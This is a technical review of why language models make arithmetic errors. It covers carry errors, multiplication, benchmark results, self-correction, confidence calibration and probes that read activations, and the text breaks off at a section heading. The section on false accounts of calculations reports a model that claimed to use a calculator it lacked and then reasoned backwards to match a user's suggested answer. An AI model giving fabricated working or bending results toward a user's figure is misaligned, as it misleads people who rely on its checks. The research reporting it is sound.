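The copying error is the easiest to spot because the text contradicts itself. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the set-up error, which makes it the hardest to spot, since 15 × 53 does equal 795. If the model gives only the final dose, a reader can't tell which of the three errors occurred.

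Language models can make copying errors even when software does the arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro add long numbers with the option of running code. It usually wrote a short Python script and was far more accurate than without one. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the script's answer.

Misreading the numbers seems to be a minor problem compared with miscalculating. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplication problems in numerals, number words, images and audio. The models could perceive the numbers accurately in every form but still failed to multiply them exactly.

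### Looking one digit ahead

Many calculation errors in addition problems involve carries. In both 147 + 251 = 398 and 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds receive a carry only if the units produce one. A model that writes from left to right has to anticipate that carry to choose between 3 and 4 as the first digit.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that models use only the next digit position to predict a carry. For example, they compute the hundreds digit using the tens column but not the units. This usually works, because a tens column that adds up to 8 or less never produces a carry and one that adds up to 10 or more always does. If it adds up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, so the model can get the hundreds digit wrong.

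Just before Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B wrote the hundreds digit of an answer, probes trained on their activations could identify that digit well. The probes identified the units digit less than 24 per cent of the time at every layer, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. They did noticeably better on the tens digit than on the units digit.

The errors also occur where the proposal predicts. The table gives the percentage of correct hundreds digits, with 100 sums per row:

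| Tens digits add up to | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Less than 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| More than 9 | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

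Llama 3 avoids this problem with three-digit answers because it writes them as one token. It has the same weakness on six-digit sums, which take two tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version got the thousands digit, the last digit of the first token, right 79 per cent of the time when there were no carries. This fell to 67 per cent when the hundreds produced a carry, and to 48 per cent when a carry from the tens had to pass through hundreds that added up to 9. The lookahead limit can't explain why the model got about a fifth of these digits wrong even without carries.

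An intervention on Gemma 2 9B supports the idea that the model uses the next digit. Baeumel and colleagues took the activations of the neurons for the tens digit from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry, and inserted them while the model computed 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

However, a model that guessed whenever the tens added up to 9 would be right only about half the time, and all the models in the table did better. They must have some information about the units. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an account that allows for this. It uses a quantity called the carry potential, which adds up the columns to the right, dividing the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on. For the hundreds digit of the two sums above, this gives

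147 + 251: 9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98, so the carry is 0

147 + 255: 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1.

The carry is the whole-number part of the carry potential. If the model represents the potential with a little noise, it can easily mistake 0.98 for 1.02 and carry 1 instead of 0. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, errors are concentrated where the potential is close to a whole number. On this view, models take distant columns into account, but too imprecisely to get the carry right in these cases.

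A wrong first digit also affects the digits after it. When a model starts the answer to 246 + 155 (401) with a 3, it tends to write 391 rather than 301. When it starts the answer to 256 + 142 (398) with a 4, it tends to write 400. The later digits partly compensate for the mistake, so the wrong answer looks plausible.

### Sums of several numbers

Carries become harder to predict as more numbers are added. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, and four units digits can produce a carry from 0 to 3. The tens column can therefore total 28 to 31, so a model that ignores the units can't reliably predict whether the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3.

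With *k* numbers, up to ten, the largest possible carry is *k* − 1. A column is ambiguous if its sum is within that distance of the next multiple of ten:

| Numbers to add | Largest carry | Ambiguous if the column sum ends in | Predicted accuracy on the first digit | The same if all digits are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 to 9 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 8 | 7 | 3 to 9 | 66.4% | 65% |
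| 10 | 9 | 1 to 9 | 55.5% | 55% |

The fourth column contains Baeumel and colleagues' own predictions, which treat every possible column sum as equally likely. The last column is more realistic, because two random digits add up to 9 more often than to any other number. The measured accuracy of Gemma 2 and Mistral followed the predictions closely but fell below them for sums of eight to ten numbers. On sums of two numbers, Gemma 2 9B got 98.8 per cent of first digits correct, which is higher than predicted, although Baeumel and colleagues describe their predictions as an upper bound.

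### A small model that cannot pass a carry along

Researchers can trace this kind of failure in more detail in a model that only adds. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer Transformer on five-digit sums. It learned to handle 45 + 55 = 100 but not 445 + 555 = 1000.

The model computes each digit of the answer separately, using three attention heads. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the two digits in that column. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to 9, and the third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. The MLP then combines the three results. In 45 + 55, the carry that creates the hundreds digit starts two columns away, so the model can detect it. In 445 + 555, the carry that creates the thousands digit has to pass through two columns that each add up to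 9. It starts three columns away, which is too far for any of the heads to detect.

*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) reports that its one-layer model gets about 1 per cent of sums wrong, typically ones like 77778 + 22222 = 100000. Such sums are rare, since three given columns all add up to 9 in only one of every thousand random sums. The researchers added more of them to the training data and found that two layers with three heads each were enough for an accuracy above 99.999 per cent.

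These larger models sort each pair of digits into one of three groups: pairs that always produce a carry, pairs that never do, and pairs that add up to 9, which produce a carry only if they receive one. They then resolve the uncertain cases from right to left before writing the first digit of the answer. Quirke and colleagues found this method in all fifteen of their two-layer addition models, which handled numbers of 5 to 15 digits. A Transformer can therefore learn to handle long chains of carries. General language models have many more layers than these, so their trouble with carries probably comes more from what they learn from ordinary text than from having too few layers.

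### Long additions in commercial models

Larger models make similar mistakes on longer numbers. Bie and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Across all lengths and models, at least a quarter of the answers were wrong.

Two types of mistake account for 87.9 per cent of these errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column totals 9, as it could in the tens column of 147 + 251, or fails to carry when a column totals 10, as it could in the tens column of 147 + 255. In a misalignment error, it shifts one of the numbers left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place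 to the left gives 5,679,006.

Misaligning the numbers usually makes the whole answer wrong, so a reader who has a rough idea of the total may notice. A carry error is harder to notice because it often changes only a digit or two. Most of Claude's errors were carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that the digits divided evenly into its three-digit tokens.

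Close carry errors occur largely at random. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

About one column in five is a close carry. If *p*, the chance of an error at each close carry, is 1 per cent, a model would avoid such errors in about 96 per cent of 20-digit sums but only 82 per cent of 100-digit sums. This formula fits the observed errors well for some models, especially Gemma 3 27B. Several others made fewer errors than it predicts at the last close carry in a sum.

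### Why multiplication is harder

In addition, each column contains one pair of digits, and the carry between two numbers is never more than 1. In multiplication, a column combines several products. If a(*i*) and b(*j*) are the digits of the two factors, counted from 0 at the units, then column *k* comes to

t(*k*) = Σ a(*i*) · b(*j*) + r(*k* − 1), summed over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*,

where r(*k* − 1) is the carry from the previous column. The last digit of t(*k*) goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 38, the units come to 7 × 8 = 56, so the model writes 6 and carries 5. The tens come to 7 × 3 + 4 × 8 + 5 = 58, which gives 8 and another carry of 5. The hundreds come to 4 × 3 + 5 = 17, and the answer is 1786. With four-digit factors, the thousands digit already depends on ten separate products.

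Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer Transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. The model wrote the units digit first, so it did not have to anticipate carries as it would when writing from left to right. It still got only less than 1 per cent of the complete answers right, although about 81 per cent of the digits were correct. It learned the digits at both ends but never the four in the middle, which combine the most products of individual digits. A 12-layer version did no better. A larger model may still do better, since Bai and colleagues cite one with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent.

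The same two-layer design reached 100 per cent accuracy with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the question and answer remained. In the resulting model, the first layer selects pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier token positions. The second layer then retrieves the information needed for each digit of the answer.

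Bai and colleagues also trained a model without written steps but with the additional task of predicting t(*k*) for every column. It reached 99 per cent. Both results show that the architecture can represent the method, but ordinary training on questions and answers doesn't produce it.

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, where a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that these dependencies come from how the problem is laid out. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A 321-parameter network trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

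A small Transformer given the same grid failed on numbers longer than those in its training. The successful network also repeats its rule more often for longer numbers, while a language model has a fixed number of layers for each token. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Multiplication consists of simple local steps, but a language model receives the numbers in a line and must complete many steps in each pass, although a chain of thought gives it more passes.

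Small pretrained models still make many multiplication errors. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) had five models with up to about 3 billion parameters answer 16,991 problems directly. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8 per cent for Qwen3.5 0.8B. Gemma 4 E2B got 40 per cent of products of two-digit numbers right, but only 2.6 per cent for three-digit numbers.

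The carry account of addition errors doesn't transfer well to multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to two-digit products in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, it predicted the errors worse than a constant error rate would, although accuracy did fall as the number of carries rose. In the same model, 92.7 per cent of wrong tens digits matched the correct digit in being odd or even, compared with 44.4 per cent expected by chance. This could be because the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the exact digit, as it could with a circle of period 2. But the researchers did not examine the model's activations, and they found no such pattern in Llama or Gemma.

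This model's wrong answers were off by 1.1 per cent on average. A rough estimate would rarely reveal such an error, or the scattered wrong digits in addition.

### Training on the geometry of numbers

If errors come from imprecise number codes, making the codes more precise should reduce them. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on the month questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers by ordinary addition. The model again made no mistakes when the starting month and the number of months added up to at most 12. Over all 1,074 questions, with sums of up to 96, it got only 36.3 per cent right.

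They then trained a small set of additional weights on questions with sums of up to 24. Ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards the correct month, raised overall accuracy to 71.9 per cent. It also made the circles in the model's activations more regular, although the training did not reward regularity.

A second version of the training ignored the model's answers and instead moved the vectors for the starting month and the number of months towards evenly spaced positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. This raised accuracy to 73.3 per cent. The small advantage over ordinary fine-tuning means little, because Todd and colleagues report the best of several configurations for each method.

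Irregular circles may accompany errors without directly causing them. When the researchers copied the improved positions on the circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the circles must therefore have changed something else that the model needs, but the experiment does not identify what.

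### How often current models err without tools

Simple arithmetic errors have become very rare in leading models. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 multiply every pair of whole numbers up to 126 and give only the answer. It got all 15,876 products right. Its first error was on 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. As such errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a detector's warnings.

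Sato defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest problem size up to which it makes no errors. This can be much lower than an accuracy figure suggests. Qwen2.5 72B got 98.6 per cent of products right up to 99 × 99, but made its first error with a factor of 43. The horizon also depends on the wording of the question. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts.

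Models have also improved quickly at longer multiplications. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven products, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, no model solved the longest one, although the answer used for grading was slightly wrong at the time. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. The models could write out intermediate steps. Seven fixed problems are also too few to estimate a low error rate.

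Errors persist with long numbers and less common formats. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested models on 44 combinations of tasks and formats, including arithmetic, comparison and digit counting with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation:

| Model | Usual lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
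| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

More reasoning can reduce some errors but introduce others. With high thinking, Gemini 3 works through a long chain of thought before answering. On longer numbers, this raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points on calculation and digit tasks and by 9 points on tasks such as comparing or converting numbers. But it did worse on numbers of the usual length, and it used 21 times as many tokens.

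These scores probably overstate the arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 75.7 per cent of Ni's school-level word problems right, although Ni notes that leading models get more than 95 per cent on the well-known test those problems are derived from. Some of the shortfall may come from the format of the answers or the grading. Ni describes division as the hardest of the basic operations. Models often drop the minus sign when a subtraction gives a negative result.

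## How well a model checks and explains its own arithmetic

The simplest way to monitor a model's arithmetic is to ask the model whether its figure is right, which can be done without access to activations, a trained probe or other software. If a model has written "15 × 24 = 350, so give 350 mg", a follow-up question might reveal that the dose should be 360 mg. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides such a check into three tasks: noticing that a solution contains an error, finding the first wrong step and correcting it. Monitoring requires only the first, because a person or a calculator can do the rest.

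### Judging a worked solution

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether four small models can detect errors. Each prompt contained a word problem and a short solution, for example that Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples, so she has 13 apples in total. The prompt ended with "The above reasoning is", and the model had to continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid", without first writing out any working.

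The researchers put a wrong number in place of the sum, the final answer or both. They counted a success only if the model rejected the flawed solution and also accepted the correct version of it. Random guessing would achieve this for a quarter of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of successes:

| Model | Only the sum is wrong | Only the final answer is wrong | Both show the same wrong number |
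|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

The models usually noticed when a calculated result disagreed with the number stated after it, as in 5 + 8 = 16 followed by "13 apples", but usually missed the error when the text repeated it, as in "16 apples". Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse than random guessing on these pairs because it called most of the flawed solutions valid. The math-trained version of Qwen was the best at spotting disagreements but the worst at spotting repeated errors.

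The models could do the arithmetic, since all four gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equations themselves. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a similar gap for word problems in general, where models struggle to assess solutions even though this is arguably easier than producing them.

### Heads that compare digits

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster approximation of activation patching to find the connections between components that affect the models' choice between "valid" and "invalid". In every model, less than 0.1 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce the full model's preference. Many of these connections lead to attention heads in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

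The researchers call some of these attention heads consistency heads, because they compare numbers that are already in the text. One of them is in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers and reads numbers digit by digit. At each digit of the final answer, this head attends strongly to the corresponding digit of the sum if the two match. In the experiment, every sum and every wrong number lay between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and only the second could differ:

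| Solution | Second digits | Attention between them | Typical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 13 apples | 3 and 3 | High | Valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 6 and 3 | Low | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 6 and 6 | High | Valid |

This head does not distinguish the last solution from the first. Other heads instead attend strongly to digits that differ, but they too only compare the two written numbers.

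To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 1.5B solutions with the same wrong number in both places, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from solutions whose numbers disagreed. The model became much better at rejecting the flawed solutions. The other three models improved too, and in Qwen2.5-Math two heads were enough. However, the inserted patterns had to be more than three times as strong as normal, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict but not that they alone determine it.

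A model that checks in this way could catch the copying error in the dose example, where 360 becomes 630 in the next sentence. It would miss the calculation error, because 350 appears both times.

### A result that arrives too late

The models can compute 5 + 8 but don't use the result to check the solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues think this is because the result becomes available too late. They trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the residual stream while the model processed a flawed solution. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads are in the middle layers. An attention head in layer 12 can only copy what earlier tokens' vectors contain after layer 11, so it can't use a sum that the model completes around layer 20.

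If this explanation is right, supplying the result in an earlier layer should help. The researchers took the vector after layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum, the 1 in 16. The model is predicting the next digit there, so the vector should contain information about the correct digit, 3. They added this vector to the one in layer 1 at the second digit, the 6. The early layers then had both the written digit and the computed digit at the same position.

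With this addition, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Its accuracy when only the sum was wrong did not fall much, so the added vector did not make the model reject everything. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 Mini also improved considerably, but Llama 3.2 only modestly.

The timing explanation fits some of the four models better than others. In Phi-3 Mini, which was the best at catching repeated errors, probes could already read the sum fairly well in the middle layers. But probes could also do this to some extent in Qwen2.5-Math, which was the worst. A model may therefore need to have the result early enough to check its answer properly, but it also has to use that result.

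The experiment shows how a model could better check someone else's arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could catch its own calculation errors. The researchers planted errors in sums that the models can do perfectly, so the later layers contained the right result. If a model computes 5 + 8 as 16, its later layers will probably favour 16 as well, and the remedy of passing their result to an earlier layer would only confirm the error.

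### A calculation the model only claims to make

Another way to check a figure is to ask the model for its working, but the account it gives can be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, then described the method used for written addition. Lindsey and colleagues also examined cases where the model claimed to make a calculation that it probably never made.

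Researchers traced three of the model's responses with the same method they used for 36 + 59. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The trace shows that it computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and arrived at 0.8. The steps it wrote out matched these internal steps.

In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and then gave a number. The trace contains no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, making a claim without regard for whether it is true. They caution that their method misses part of what happens in the model, so the guess could still draw on, for instance, the fact that cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

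In the third case, the question involved the same cosine, but the user also mentioned that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine. The actual value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the user's 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. They also varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's steps consistently led to that answer. In the square-root problem, the model always found the correct root and final answer, though with some second-guessing.

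This matters because people often give a model their own figure to check. If a clerk writes "I get 4,120 in tax, is that right?", a model that can't do the calculation may write steps that lead to 4,120. The clerk can avoid this by asking for the tax without mentioning a figure. These three responses show that written working can be false, but they don't show how often it is. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and they could not explain why the model used the user's answer.

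### Errors in the model's own text

Models are also worse at correcting an error in their own response than the same error in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in both places and let the model continue. When the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, one model explained that the answer is 2. When its own response began with the same claim, the model ended the response without correcting it.

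Tsui measures this difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's),

where accuracy is the share of responses that still reach the correct final answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the source of the error makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own text. The average over 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 one of 41.4 per cent.

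The models in *The Validation Gap* missed errors even in the user's message, whereas Tsui's models corrected many of them, probably because they could write before settling on an answer. A model that writes 5 + 8 = 13 during its check puts the correct sum into the text, where even its early layers can compare it with the incorrect 16.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections. On word problems with planted errors, the trained model recovered from 55.6 per cent of the user's errors and 36.3 per cent of its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 36.3/55.6, or 35 per cent, down from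 97 per cent before this training.

Simply adding the word "Wait" after the planted error had a large effect without any training. The table shows how often models then reached the correct answer, averaged over three sets of problems:

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
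| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

All the responses in this test contained an error, so the table doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct figure. In ordinary use most figures are correct, and a prompt that casts doubt on all of them could introduce errors.

Planted errors are also easier to correct than natural ones, because the model can often solve the problem in which the error was planted. Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, in mathematics and in factual answers. When Tsui showed these to the models as the user's errors, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Even when Sun and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to revise arithmetic steps that a trained error detector had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8 per cent of the real errors, though it left the correct steps unchanged.

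### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before the answer, are much better at recovering from errors. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small or negative. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6 per cent of its own errors in word problems and 88.9 per cent of the user's. The 8-billion-parameter version was less consistent, with a blind spot of 13 per cent on the word problems but 49 per cent on trivial questions.

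*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also reports tests in which researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model whose accuracy did not fall meaningfully. But on a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are not reasoning models, recovered about as well as the reasoning model QwQ 32B. In one response, the model corrected a discount of 50 per cent to the 30 per cent given in the problem, then recalculated. The model could find this set-up error by comparing its working with the question.

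### Confidence as a warning

A user could also ask how confident the model is, or software could read the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Either measure would help detect errors if low confidence reliably accompanied wrong figures.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested this on word problems with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final number. The researchers compared several measures of confidence, including:

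- the average probability of the tokens in the final number
- the average probability of all tokens in the response
- p(True), for which they asked the model whether its answer was true and calculated P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

They judged each measure by its expected calibration error. This sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

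ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) · |accuracy − average confidence|, summed over the groups,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* the total. If a model is 97 per cent confident in every answer but only 35 per cent of them are correct, the error is 62 percentage points.

The table gives the results for GSMHard, a version of a school-level test called GSM8K with larger numbers. The last three columns show calibration errors in percentage points:

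| Model | Correct answers | Final number | Whole response | p(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 62.2 | 45.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8% | 72.5 | 63.6 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 32.0% | 63.7 | 58.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 81.0% | 19.0 | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.1% | 29.8 | 26.6 | 28.5 |

For each Qwen model, the accuracy and calibration error for the final number add up to almost exactly 100 per cent. Both models were therefore nearly certain of every answer, including the wrong ones, which were 19 per cent of the answers for one model and 30 per cent for the other. This happens because a model has usually written the same number in its working before it gives its final answer. If it has wrongly written "15 × 24 = 350", for example, it only has to copy 350, so the high probability of that number reflects the copying rather than the multiplication.

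Any sign of doubt is more likely to appear earlier in the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average token probability tended to rise during correct responses and fall during incorrect ones. Averaging over the whole response cut this model's calibration error from 16.6 to 5.3 points on the easier GSM8K, but the error remained large on GSMHard.

A confidence measure can be well calibrated and still fail to identify wrong answers. If a model gets 81 per cent of its answers right, assigning 81 per cent confidence to every answer gives a calibration error of zero but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Ma and colleagues adjusted the confidence scores with a method that learns from answers already marked right or wrong. For Qwen3 8B on GSMHard, this reduced the calibration error for the final number from 19.0 to 3.4 points. But the original scores were almost identical to one another,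 so the adjustment can have done little more than lower them all by about the same amount.

How well the adjustments work also depends on the model and problems they were fitted to. One fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K reduced Llama's calibration error on GSMHard by 20.9 points, but one fitted on GSMHard increased the error on GSM8K by 18.9 points. An adjustment fitted to Qwen3 4B's answers on GSM8K increased Llama's calibration error on the same test by 45.8 points.

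Another way to judge a signal is by how well it ranks wrong answers above right ones. *REWIND* (2026) uses the average entropy of the next-token probabilities as a sign of uncertainty. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, incorrect responses had an average entropy of 0.371, compared with 0.177 for correct ones. A randomly chosen incorrect response would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 75 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. This could help decide which responses to check first, but many wrong ones would still have low entropy.

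Xiong and colleagues, cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), found that when models state their confidence in words, the figures mostly lie between 80 and 100 per cent and are usually multiples of 5. Such a coarse scale can't distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, a difference that matters for payments. Studies also disagree on whether stated confidence is better or worse than token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers. This research covers many kinds of questions, so it provides little evidence about arithmetic in particular.

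Training can improve these signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method on a measure that combines stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers. The measure's calibration error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on material similar to the training data. On other material it fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which was still almost twice the error on similar material.

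### From small models to large ones

One version of *The Validation Gap* offers its explanation for current language models in general, while the version published in November 2025 limits it to smaller ones. The narrower claim is safer, because Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only single-digit additions in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Their tests don't show whether large models rely on consistency heads to the same extent. The timing problem is more general, because an early layer in a Transformer can't use a result that is only computed in a later one. A larger model may compute 5 + 8 in an earlier layer, but it could face the same problem with harder sums if it has to judge immediately whether they are correct.

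The failure to correct visible errors carries over least well to other models. It was still substantial in Claude Sonnet 4, but training on reasoning removes most of it. Overconfidence in final numbers also appears in at least one small reasoning model, Qwen3 8B. It arises because the model is copying a number from its working, and this cause does not depend on model size. False accounts of a calculation also occur beyond small open models, since the cosine example comes from a commercial one.

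Large models still give wrong answers to arithmetic problems, even though they have become better at correcting themselves. When Bie and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on long additions, both gave wrong sums. A response counted as correct if any number in it was the right sum, so a model that corrected a wrong sum within its response would have passed. Asking the models to check their answers might have caught some of the errors, but the researchers did not do this. A second attempt by the same model is not an independent check, however. If GPT-5 repeats an addition in the same format, for example, its tokenizer groups the digits in the same way, so the same misalignment could recur.

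## Whether a wrong answer can be detected in the activations before it is written

A model that checks its own figures often misses its own mistakes, so researchers have also looked for signs of an error in the activations. Suppose Gemma 2 2B is about to get 246 + 155 wrong. The sum is 401, but the model will write 391. At the equals sign it has not written any digit yet, and a probe might read three different things there:

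| What the probe reads | Report for 246 + 155 | Use to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The model's coming answer | First digit 3 | None by itself |
| The correct answer | First digit 4 | An alarm if the model writes 3, and a correction |
| The chance of an error | Probably wrong | An alarm without a correction |

Success with one of these does not imply success with the others. It is hardest to show that a probe reads the correct answer from the model, because a probe that outputs the correct sum may have added the two numbers itself instead of reading a sum the model had computed.

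### Reading the model's next digit

Sun and colleagues tested all three possibilities on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model two worked examples, followed by sums of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. They recorded the residual stream at the equals sign in each of the 26 layers.

The probes read only the first digit of the answer, the hundreds digit, which is the token Gemma produces next. That digit was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 errors Gemma made on 319,972 sums. The tens digit was wrong in about 66 per cent of the errors and the units digit in 16 per cent.

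The model therefore gets only 1.04 per cent of these sums wrong, so on a random sample, a detector that labelled every answer as correct would be right 99 per cent of the time. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues built a balanced set of 800 sums, with 100 for each first digit from 2 to 9 and about as many wrong answers as right ones. They trained the probes on 560 sums and tested them on the other 240.

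One of their probes assumes that the digits lie on a circle. It computes an angle and converts it into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

digit = θ · 10/(2π).

Here x is the residual stream vector, and w₁ and w₂ are two learned lists of weights. The function atan2 gives the angle of the point with vertical coordinate w₁ · x and horizontal coordinate w₂ · x. For example, if w₁ · x is 0.59 and w₂ · x is −0.81, the point lies at 144 degrees, or 0.8π radians, and the probe outputs 4.

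Sun and colleagues compared this circular probe with three others: a linear probe that predicts the digit as a position along a line, a logistic classifier with separate weights for each digit, and a small neural network with 512 hidden units. In the last four or five layers, the circular probe, the classifier and the network all predicted the model's next digit with about 92 per cent accuracy. With 240 test sums, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so small differences between these three probes could be due to chance.

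The linear probe did poorly in every layer. That would be expected if the digits lie on a circle, because digits on opposite sides can fall at the same position along a line.

The coming digit is easy to read from the activation vector in the last layers, because the model's own final matrix computes the digit from that same vector. The reading is useful to a monitor because it can be compared with the correct digit.

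### Detectors trained on right and wrong answers

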